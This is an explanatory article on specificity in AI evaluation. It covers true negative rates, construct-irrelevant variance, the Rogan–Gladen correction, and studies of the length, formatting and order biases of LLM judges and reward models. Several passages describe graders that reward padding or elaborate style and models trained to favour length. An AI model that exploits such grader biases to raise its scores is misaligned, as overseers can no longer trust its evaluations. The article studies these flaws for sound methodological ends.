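# Specificity of Metrics and Models: Keeping Irrelevant Features Out of a Measure

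## What does it mean for a measure to be specific?

In AI evaluation, a measure is specific to the degree that it is unaffected by anything other than the property it should capture. For example, a developer might have a language model grade how helpful a chatbot's answers are. If someone adds words to an answer without changing its facts and the grade rises, the grade is responding to something other than helpfulness.

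*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which paired 50 answers with longer versions that added elaboration but no new facts, and checked which version three language models preferred. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive values favour the longer version, the models scored +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24. A grader that tracked quality alone should have scored zero or slightly below, since filler doesn't improve an answer. The same models ranked a complete answer above a truncated copy of it 100%, 88% and 100% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that they were judging quality, because the complete answer was also longer, and a grader that went by length alone would have passed too.

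A measure is anything that turns a model's behaviour or internal states into a score. Its construct is the property it should capture, such as helpfulness or honesty. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, reserve the word "construct" for abstract properties that can't be observed directly. They contrast it with a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, which can be counted. The most familiar kind of measure is the benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In GSM8K, the example Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use in *Measuring what Matters*, the tasks are grade-school maths word problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

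Two other kinds of measure are themselves models. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems, as the three graders above do. Developers train a reward model on preferences between answers, usually so that they can use its scores to train another model.

Reward models also react to padding, but they don't always favor it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K solutions rewritten to two to three times their length without changing the answer, and measured how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. DeBERTa did so 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was the concise one and 83.7% when it was the verbose one. The other four did worse when the correct solution was verbose, with the largest drop from 81.2% to 56.2%. If the scores are meant to measure correctness, both the rise and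 the drops are faults, because verbosity doesn't affect whether a solution is right.

### The true negative rate and the broader sense

Diagnostic testing has a narrower use for the word. There, specificity means the true negative rate, the share of actual negatives that a yes/no test calls negative. With TN for the number of true negatives and FP for the number of false positives:

true negative rate = TN / (TN + FP)

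Suppose a detector flags answers that contain a factual error, and we run it on 200 answers that contain none. If it passes 180 and flags 20, its true negative rate is 180/200, or 90%. The calculation does not include the detector's sensitivity, which measures how well it catches real errors. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a test calls positive.

In the broader sense, a measure is specific if its score stays the same when the construct is held fixed and something else changes. This definition also covers graded scores, such as a helpfulness grade of 7 out of 10, which have no negatives to count. The true negative rate is the special case for tests that can only answer yes or no. Let M(c, z) be the score, where c is the amount of the construct present and z is everything else about the case, such as length, tone, topic and format. A perfectly specific measure gives M(c,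 z) = M(c, z′) for any z and z′. Now let c and M take only the values 0 and 1, and consider the cases where c = 0, which differ only in z. A sound test returns 0 for all of them, so any 1 is a false positive caused by z or by chance. The true negative rate is the share of these cases for which the test returns 0.

The true negative rate does not quite capture this sense of specificity. An irrelevant feature can also hide a real positive, as when a detector misses a factual error because the prose around it is fluent. That failure lowers sensitivity and leaves the true negative rate unchanged. The rate also depends on which negatives the tester collects. A detector could pass nearly every dull encyclopaedia sentence and still flag many true statements because they sound surprising.

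Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, on validating analytical procedures covers both situations. A test that identifies a substance must come out positive on samples that contain it and negative on samples that do not. The laboratory must also confirm that the test does not come out positive on materials with a similar structure, so that it cannot pass only because the negative samples were easy to distinguish. For a test that reports an amount, the guidance recommends adding impurities to the product and showing that the result does not change. Padding an answer with filler to see whether its score changes is the same kind of experiment.

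### Interference, discriminant validity and Messick's two threats

The broad idea is most literal in analytical chemistry, where a chemist wants to measure one substance, the analyte, in a mixture where other substances may produce a similar signal. In *Selectivity in Analytical Chemistry*, Vessman, Stefan and colleagues (2001) define selectivity as the extent to which a method can determine the analyte without interference from components that behave similarly. The paper is a recommendation from IUPAC, the international body for chemical terminology, and it discourages using "specificity" for this property. It treats selectivity as a matter of degree and specificity as absolute, and few if any methods are specific in that sense. By that rule, the graded property discussed here should also be called selectivity. Usage has not fully settled even in chemistry, and the FDA guidance uses the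 two words side by side. The caution behind the rule is sound either way, because a measure can only approach zero interference, and in practice one needs to know how much interference remains and what causes it.

Psychologists had the same problem, but they did not know what was in the mixture. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that researchers usually defend a new test by showing that it agrees with other tests of the same trait, which is called convergent validity. They argued that a test also needs discriminant validity, which is evidence that it does not agree too well with tests of something else.

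Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at .23 to .31, but with subtests of mental alertness, which was supposed to be a different thing, at .29 to .48. These figures gave no sign of a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske also treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and counted any part of the score that came from the method as invalid. For example, in a 1920 study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at .63, far more than the two qualities plausibly do, apparently because the raters' general impression of a teacher affected both ratings.

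Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply discriminant validity to AI. Their running example is a measure of how much text in a system's output demeans social groups. They suggest comparing its scores with scores for hostility and negative sentiment, especially on outputs that are hostile or negative but demean nobody. These outputs serve the same purpose as the structurally similar materials in chemists' tests. Wallach and colleagues add that very low agreement would also be suspicious, since demeaning text is often hostile. Discriminant validity therefore requires two measures to differ where their constructs differ, but the measures can still be related.

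Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), included these concerns in a general account of validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a statement about the construct. He named two major threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the test is too broad, and scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick held that both threats operate in every assessment. Salaudeen and colleagues cover both threats when they ask whether olympiad maths problems, used as a test of reasoning, capture all the components of reasoning and only those. Specificity concerns the second part of that question, whether the problems capture only components of reasoning.

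Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Irrelevant easiness arises when the wording gives away the answer or when a test-taker has already read the passage. Both problems occur in AI benchmarks. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% require answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce, and questions are easier for a model that has seen them in training.

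### Why more questions do not cure it

Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as excess *reliable* variance, and the adjective matters. It separates a lack of specificity from plain noise. One can write a score X as a sum of three parts:

X = C + N + E

C is the part of the score that comes from the construct. N is the irrelevant but systematic part, such as a bonus for length, and it recurs every time the measurement is repeated. E is random error from the chance selection of questions or from a judge that grades the same answer differently on different runs, and a large E makes a measure unreliable. A large N makes a measure unspecific, though it may still be perfectly reliable. Underrepresentation means that C covers only part of the construct, so it has no separate term.

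The usual remedy for a noisy measure is to average over more items. Suppose several systems each answer k questions, and that C and N for a given system are the same on every question while E is drawn afresh each time. If the three parts are unrelated to one another, the variance of the average, that is, the spread of scores between systems, is

Var(average of X) = Var(C) + Var(N) + Var(E)/k

Only the last term shrinks. With invented values of 4 for Var(C), 1 for Var(N) and 5 for Var(E), the result is as follows.

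| Questions averaged | Share of variance that is repeatable (C and N) | Share that comes from the construct (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 91% | 73% |
| 100 | 99% | 79% |
| no limit | 100% | 80% |

Adding questions raises reliability towards 100%, but the construct's share of the score levels off at 80%. The extra questions help by removing noise, which narrows the error bars. However, the error bars don't show that one-fifth of the score still reflects something other than the construct.

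Averaging can reduce N if the irrelevant influence changes from item to item. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that scores on some maths benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data. Adding a thousand problems with the same sort of numbers would leave that influence in place, but adding problems whose numbers vary independently of everything else would let some of it cancel. Differences in N between systems distort a ranking, but an irrelevant bonus that is the same for every system does not. If every chatbot pads its answers to the same degree and the judge rewards them all equally for it, every score is too high but the order is still right.

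### Irrelevant to what?

The distinction between C and N depends on what the measure is for, and can't be read from the score itself. A polite tone that raises a factuality score is contamination, but a politeness score should rise with it. Campbell and Fiske recognized that their distinction between trait and method depended on the test builder's intentions. Most testers treat a tendency to agree with whatever the questionnaire puts forward as a nuisance, but it is the object of study for anyone measuring acquiescence. The same is true of output format in AI. Producing well-formed structured output is irrelevant to a test of mathematical reasoning, but one benchmark in the review by Bean and colleagues lists it as a sub-ability of the "agentic capabilities" it measures.

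This can be abused, because anyone whose helpfulness score turns out to reward length can claim that thoroughness was always part of helpfulness. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" as American maths teachers had defined it. He left it to evidence and argument to settle whether a feature is part of the construct. That at least requires someone to define the construct, preferably before seeing the scores.

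Many language-model benchmarks lack a stated and widely agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of the definitions, 52.2% were widely agreed and 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one ("harmlessness" is an example). If both figures hold, about 41% of the benchmarks had a stated and widely agreed construct. However, the share of definitions that were widely agreed is better reported as "about half" than as 52.2%. The paper's own codebook counts 225 contested phenomena and 203 agreed ones, which reverses the majority, and agreement between reviewers who coded the same paper was moderate (.524 on an index where 0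 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure. They recommend that authors measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Where there is no agreed definition, they suggest at least saying what the construct excludes, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. For specificity, this may be the more useful half of a definition, since it names in advance some of the things that should not affect the score. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, or anything after 2024, so current practice may be better or worse than these figures.

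## How do specificity and sensitivity work together?

A judge that fails every answer has a true negative rate of 100%, because it never passes a bad one, and a judge that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 100%. Neither judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so a measure needs both properties. The harm from a shortfall in either depends on the mix of real successes and failures among the answers.

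### How false passes distort a pass rate

Suppose an LLM judge marks a system's answers as pass or fail. Its sensitivity is 0.90, so it passes 90% of the answers that really succeed. Its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.80, so it also passes 20% of the answers that fail. If the system really succeeds on 30% of its tasks, the judge reports a pass rate of

0.90 × 30% + 0.20 × 70% = 27% + 14% = 41%

Of those 41 points, 14 are false passes. The judge also misses 3 points of real successes, which partly offsets the false passes. Raising the sensitivity to 1.00 would therefore make the pass rate less accurate, at 44%, while raising the TNR to 0.90 would bring it down to 34%. The TNR matters more here because failures outnumber successes by seven to three. If the system really succeeded 90% of the time, the same judge would give a pass rate of 83%, and missed successes would cause most of the error.

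The two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate is two-thirds. This judge overrates systems below that rate and underrates systems above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this rate as the false pass rate divided by the sum of the false pass and false fail rates (here 0.20/0.30).

Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can undo the distortion. Let θ be the true success rate and p the observed pass rate. Then

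p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

p = (sensitivity + TNR − 1) × θ + (1 − TNR)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (sensitivity + TNR − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21/0.70, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

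Suppose another system really succeeds 40% of the time. The judge passes 48% of its answers, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to seven, but the order is still right. The order can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose a system succeeds only 30% of the time but writes so fluently that the judge's TNR on its answers falls to 0.60. Its observed pass rate is then 27% + 28% = 55%, which ranks it above the 40% system.

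| System | True rate | TNR on its answers | Observed | Corrected with TNR 0.80 | Corrected with its own TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style, weaker | 30% | 0.80 | 41% | 30% | 30% |
| Plain style, stronger | 40% | 0.80 | 48% | 40% | 40% |
| Fluent style, weaker | 30% | 0.60 | 55% | 50% | 30% |

If the evaluator measured the TNR on plainly written answers and applied it to all three systems, the correction would widen the false lead from seven points to ten. The formula removes the measured average error, but it can't remove an irrelevant influence that differs between the systems unless the evaluator measures each system's error rates separately.

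### What the correction needs

Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to LLM judges, and the 2026 paper *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the same estimator. In practice, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unknown, so humans label a calibration set and the evaluator estimates both rates from it.

The method treats the human labels as correct and assumes that annotators either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. The judge must also do better than chance, meaning that sensitivity and TNR add up to more than 1. The most demanding assumption is that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the answers being tested.

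However, the formula allows the share of successes to differ between the two sets, which is an advantage over some alternatives. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the formula under such shifts and found an average bias below 0.007. The paper's own method, which calibrates a continuous judge score, was off by as much as 0.14 in either direction, although it needed fewer labels for the same precision.

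Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models replied better. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treated the human votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they estimated the judge's error rates on 10% of the labelled pairs and applied the correction to the rest. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

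Their variance formula shows what causes such width. In the example above, suppose the judge has graded so many answers that the 41% is practically exact, and humans have labelled 100 successes and 100 failures for calibration. The corrected estimate is then 30%, plus or minus about 8 points. About 90% of that variance comes from uncertainty about the TNR, since most of the system's answers are failures. Labelling roughly 150 failures and 50 successes instead would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

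Without a judge, 200 human labels on a random sample of the system's answers would give a margin of error of about 6 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they examined improved on the precision of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on that precision under their criterion.

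Too few labelled negatives can make the correction meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the judge's TNR was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed pass rate is lower than the estimated false pass rate, which can easily happen with only three labels.

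### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The correction saves the most labour when one calibration set serves many systems, but sharing a set requires the judge to err at the same rates on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in the last column.

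| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge scores | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |

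In biology Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges put Qwen well ahead, and the correction with shared rates made the error larger. The intervals around both the uncorrected and corrected estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have taken these wrong results as firm. Mistral Large's Youden's J was a warning sign. It was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided the confident error but made the intervals too wide to use.

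The maths results are more worrying, because the diagnostics looked acceptable. J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore uses J, and the difference in J between models, to detect problems but not to confirm that a comparison is valid.

Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the average of the human labels on a model's own answers. It then adjusts that average according to how the judge's average score on the full test set differs from its average on the labelled answers. When the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In maths, PPI++ brought the estimated difference to within about a point of the true one. In biology, it correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but made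 its lead about three times too large.

The same problem arises when an evaluator compares two prompts given to the same models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the error for each condition as a signed bias:

bias = false positive rate × (1 − true rate) − false negative rate × true rate

The reported difference between two conditions is off by the difference between their biases. In the worked example, the bias is +25 points for the fluent system and +8 for the plain one. This 17-point difference makes the fluent system appear 7 points ahead when it is actually 10 points behind.

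Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. It leaves out true negatives, so it can be high even when the true negative rate (TNR) is low. The scorer's false positive rate was 1 in 38 under one prompt and 7 in 21 under another, but these counts are small, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates across the six prompts.

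A more informative test, on 300 matched cases, compared a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral request to reconsider. The confident prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer, but by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, according to another language model that rated the same responses. No human labelled the responses, so the seven-point discrepancy is a disagreement between two automated graders. It still shows that a high pooled F1 was not enough to establish whether the prompt had an effect. Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on another pair of prompts, with 48 labelled responses for each, and got an estimate of +3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

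### The same pair for graded measures

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to measure the specificity and sensitivity of graded scores. A construct-preserving edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and a construct-changing edit alters it. The same edit can be either kind, depending on the construct. Making a sentence more formal, for example, is construct-changing only if the judge is grading something like tone. An edit's size doesn't determine its kind, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false, while a rewritten paragraph may keep its meaning.

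A judge's profile is then a pair of numbers:

S = the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = the share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

S measures specificity in the broad sense, for the edits the tester has chosen, and R measures sensitivity. If we treat the judge as a yes/no test of whether the construct has changed, S is its true negative rate.

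A judge that always returns the same verdict scores (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after any edit scores (0, 1). Chen and colleagues also prove that neither number limits the other. For any probabilities s and r, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a construct-preserving edit and change it with probability r after a construct-changing one, because no edit belongs to both classes. Although such a judge is artificial, the result means tests that only pad, reformat or reorder answers can show that a judge is stable, but not whether it would detect a worse answer.

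R is equally uninformative without S. A judge that grades erratically will change many verdicts after construct-changing edits, simply because it changes many verdicts.

A single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. Youden's J for detecting a change, S + R − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for both the constant judge and the one that always flips. Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single number can do this, on the grounds that the average of S and R is 0.5 for both broken judges. A single number does lose the balance between the two kinds of error, though, and the pass-rate example shows why that balance matters.

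The balance also depends on the judge's threshold. If a small change in grade is enough to change the verdict, R rises and S falls. Suppose that at their default settings, one judge has S = 0.10 and R = 0.90, and another has S = 0.95 and R = 0.10. The second is the better judge, despite its much lower R, if it would reach S = 0.15 at a setting where R is 0.90 and is ahead by the same margin at every other setting. A fair comparison therefore uses the whole curve of (S, R) pairs, or compares R at the same level of S. To get such a curve from commercial models, Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and applied a range of cut-offs themselves.

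### Seven judges tested in both directions

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One family of models made small edits to well-supported sentences, and a second family checked that each edit changed only what it was meant to change. For each of the 478 items, three human annotators saw both versions in random order, without knowing which was the edit, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85.2% of items on average. The test kept only the items where a majority confirmed the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the construct and 96 that preserved it. Models from a third group of families acted as the judges.

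When each judge was set to an S of at least 0.90, the seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. They kept their verdicts after about 19 in 20 irrelevant edits, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that made the claim too strong.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Items | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Yes | 25 | 44.5% |
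| Remove the conditions of the observation | Yes | 33 | 37.9% |
| Restate a single observation as a standing fact | Yes | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 34 | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 22 | 8.4% |
| Make the register more formal | No | 54 | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 20 | 2.9% |

All seven judges noticed changes in what a claim covers more often than changes in how firmly it is stated (38.3% versus 26.2% overall). The grouping of edits into these two types is less certain than the difference itself, because removing conditions, which counts as a change in firmness, affected verdicts more often than two of the four changes in coverage. Another way of grouping the edits also fits the data somewhat better.

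Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, with S = 0.917. GLM-4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest S, at 0.979, but had the lowest R, at 0.168 and 0.093 respectively. Someone who chose a judge for its stability alone would have picked one of these two. Part of the difference in R may come from the settings, because S was only loosely matched across judges. It ranged from 0.906 to 0.979, and some judges used too few distinct grades to allow a closer match.

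An R of 0.319 supports only limited conclusions. The edits were deliberately small, and a judge may detect a change without shifting its grade enough to cross the cut-off. The annotators had an easier task because they answered a direct question about which sentence overclaimed. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better.

S is probably too high, because the experiment did not test length. Chen and colleagues planned five construct-preserving edits but dropped the two that lengthened the sentence, because annotators agreed on only 68.9% of padded sentences and 40.4% of elaborated ones, below the 75% threshold. This was partly because some of the early padding, such as "as is well known", made a claim of its own. Even after a filter removed such phrases, one annotator held that describing something more precisely changes what the sentence claims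 about it. Dropping these edits was reasonable, but S is now based only on edits to format, register and word order. It leaves out length, an irrelevant feature that has caused some of the best-documented problems with judges.

The paper is a preprint, and its abstract reports one result that the body lists as not yet measured, namely that coverage and firmness respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate. The main profile does not depend on this result.

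### Had anyone measured both before?

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a tool that builds a metric for a given task by generating LLM judges, adding existing metrics and weighting them to match a small set of human ratings. It evaluates the resulting metrics for both "sensitivity" and "stability", and cites Campbell and Fiske's convergent and discriminant validity as the model. This is a clear counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that earlier work on judges tested invariance but, to their knowledge, never tested whether verdicts change when they should.

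Chen and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of outputs that score lower after a deliberate degradation, and stability as 1 minus the average size of the change in score after an edit that should preserve quality. Across three datasets, the metrics gave the degraded version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and their stability was also above a random baseline. Other work had also tested sensitivity. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study that planted perceptual errors in responses to see whether multimodal judges marked them down, and *Judging the Judges* included a truncation test alongside its padding experiment.

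The remaining new contribution is narrower. In *AutoMetrics*, a language model devised the degradations, and the edits meant to preserve quality came from a fixed set of hand-crafted transformations such as rephrasing and reordering. Chen and colleagues had people confirm the effect of each edit and compared the judges at a roughly fixed level of S. They also measured both quantities in the same unit, which matters for catching a judge that reacts to everything. Under the definitions of Ryan and colleagues, a metric that deducted 0.01 after every edit would score 100% for sensitivity and 0.99 for stability, although it could not tell a harmful edit from a harmless one.

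The difference in units also helps explain why detection rates are above 80% in *AutoMetrics* but 31.9% in the seven-judge experiment. *AutoMetrics* counts any drop in score, however small, as a detection, and the score can move in only two directions. In the seven-judge experiment, a single changed phrase had to move the verdict past a cut-off that kept reactions to irrelevant edits below 10%.

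## Which irrelevant features do judges and reward models reward?

Testers who change one surface feature and keep the content the same also need to know how many verdicts would have changed anyway. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 prompts three times, with identical instructions and the temperature set to zero, which should make the output most repeatable. The overall score moved by only about one point between runs, but on average 21.2% of the prompts switched between win, tie and loss. A tester who had padded the answers before the second run could have wrongly attributed those switches to length.

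Most of the switches occurred in close comparisons. When the judge had rated the two answers equally, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. Irrelevant features probably also have the most influence in close comparisons, since a small effect can change the outcome.

### Length

Recent studies disagree about whether length still biases judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges from nine providers and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. They conclude that people who validate judges under standard pairwise rubrics no longer need to make verbosity their first concern. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a large bias in a small judge and a smaller bias in stronger judges. *Judging the Judges* found that some judges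 favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones.

| Work | How length varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Unedited pairs of answers from MT-Bench | Correlation between length difference and verdict of 0.0004 to 0.0103 |
| Yang and colleagues | A fixed, innocuous padding string, on LLMBar | Verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models |
| *Judging the Judges* | Elaboration that adds no facts | Preference for the longer version of +0.24 to +0.44 in three judges, −0.04 in GPT-4o and −0.12 in Claude |

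The choice of judges does not explain the gap. MiniMax M2.7 was a judge in the first two studies, and its correlation in the audit was 0.0004.

The correlation between a judge's preferences and answer length doesn't isolate the effect of length. In MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions for which experts voted between two models' answers, the longer answer in a pair also differs from the shorter one in many other ways. A judge that marks down filler but rewards completeness could show no correlation with length. So could a judge that favors padding, if the longer answers happen to be worse for other reasons. Adding the same string to an answer avoids this problem because the rest of the answer stays fixed.

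The audit's figures are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√2391, or 0.02. A judge that ignored length completely would therefore exceed 0.0103 in either direction by chance about six times in ten, but none of the 21 judges did. Their results are not independent, because they all graded the same pairs, but the pattern still suggests that something in the calculation pulls the values towards zero. One possible cause is that the audit shows each pair in both orders, and the two presentations would cancel out if the length difference kept the same sign when the answers were swapped. Norman and colleagues plan to release every judgment, which would let others check this. They also caution that their result covers only one rubric and one definition, and does not show that verbosity bias is solved.

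The test items also matter. LLMBar is an adversarial benchmark whose answer pairs are designed to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer 46.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the best judge, GLM-5.1, reached 90%. Padding is likely to sway a judge more when the judge can barely tell which answer is better.

The evidence supports Yang and colleagues' claim that stronger judges tend to be less biased but still have some bias. Claude and GPT-4o in *Judging the Judges* come closest to the desired behaviour, because they gave padding no credit but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Judges that also handle images may be further from it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that they were more vulnerable to verbosity than to the order of the answers, and that some strongly favoured the longer of two equivalent responses.

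Chen and colleagues accept the audit's figure and look for the problem in the human labels used to validate judges. They built predictors that used only the surface form of a pair of answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing quality. RewardBench, another set of labelled pairs, was meant to prevent this by making the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. This reversed the length bias. The shorter answer is now correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that favours short answers gets undeserved credit.

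A preference for length probably begins as a reasonable inference, because longer answers are often more complete. People therefore choose them more often, and a model trained on those choices can learn to reward length itself.

### Formatting

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool that builds tests of this kind for any judge. A language model rewrites benchmark answers, a second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. Some rewrites keep the same facts but change the blank lines, spacing, indentation, wording or length, and these should not affect the grade. Others clearly break the grading rules, so the verdict should flip. The tool can also edit records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and repeat identical requests to measure random variation.

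Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges, and none did well on every benchmark. The judges did well on two safety benchmarks that mostly call for a yes or no, and worse on student essays graded from 1 to 6. Formatting tests, which changed only white space, produced the lowest average scores on every benchmark that included them except one of the safety sets.

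These results are preliminary because most of the tests used only ten samples. If a judge passes eight out of ten, the 95% interval for its pass rate is roughly 49% to 94%. The scoring also makes it hard to attribute failures to formatting, because Dev and colleagues compared each grade with the expected grade rather than with the judge's own grade for the unedited answer. A judge that misgraded the unedited essay would fail the formatting test even if the spacing had no effect on it, and such misgrading is likely to be common on a six-point scale.

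The tests on agent records measured missed violations and false alarms separately. Dev and colleagues edited 16 records so that the agent broke a rule and 16 so that it met the criteria. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in these tests, caught 11 of the violations and correctly passed 15 of the repaired records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Opus therefore had a lower sensitivity and a higher true negative rate than Gemini, but differences of three records could easily be chance.

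Evidence on reward models is stronger. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) paired correct answers with subtly wrong ones and presented both in several styles, from concise plain text to detailed text with headings and lists. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models preferred the correct answer only 46.6% of the time on average, below chance. The elaborate versions were also longer, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

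### Order of presentation

Order is the easiest feature to isolate because the tester can swap the two answers without editing either. Norman and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, so newer and larger models are not always less biased.

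A judge can have a small departure and still reverse many verdicts, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini's departure was only 1.3 points, but 13.7% of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Its reversals mostly cancelled out, and some were probably ordinary inconsistency. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but had the strongest order bias of all. This is the excess reliable variance that Messick described, and more repetitions would not have exposed it.

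Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments doesn't remove the bias either. When Yang and colleagues polled Qwen3-1.7B on each LLMBar pair, the majority verdict was correct 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, and the votes were wrong on nearly all the same pairs.

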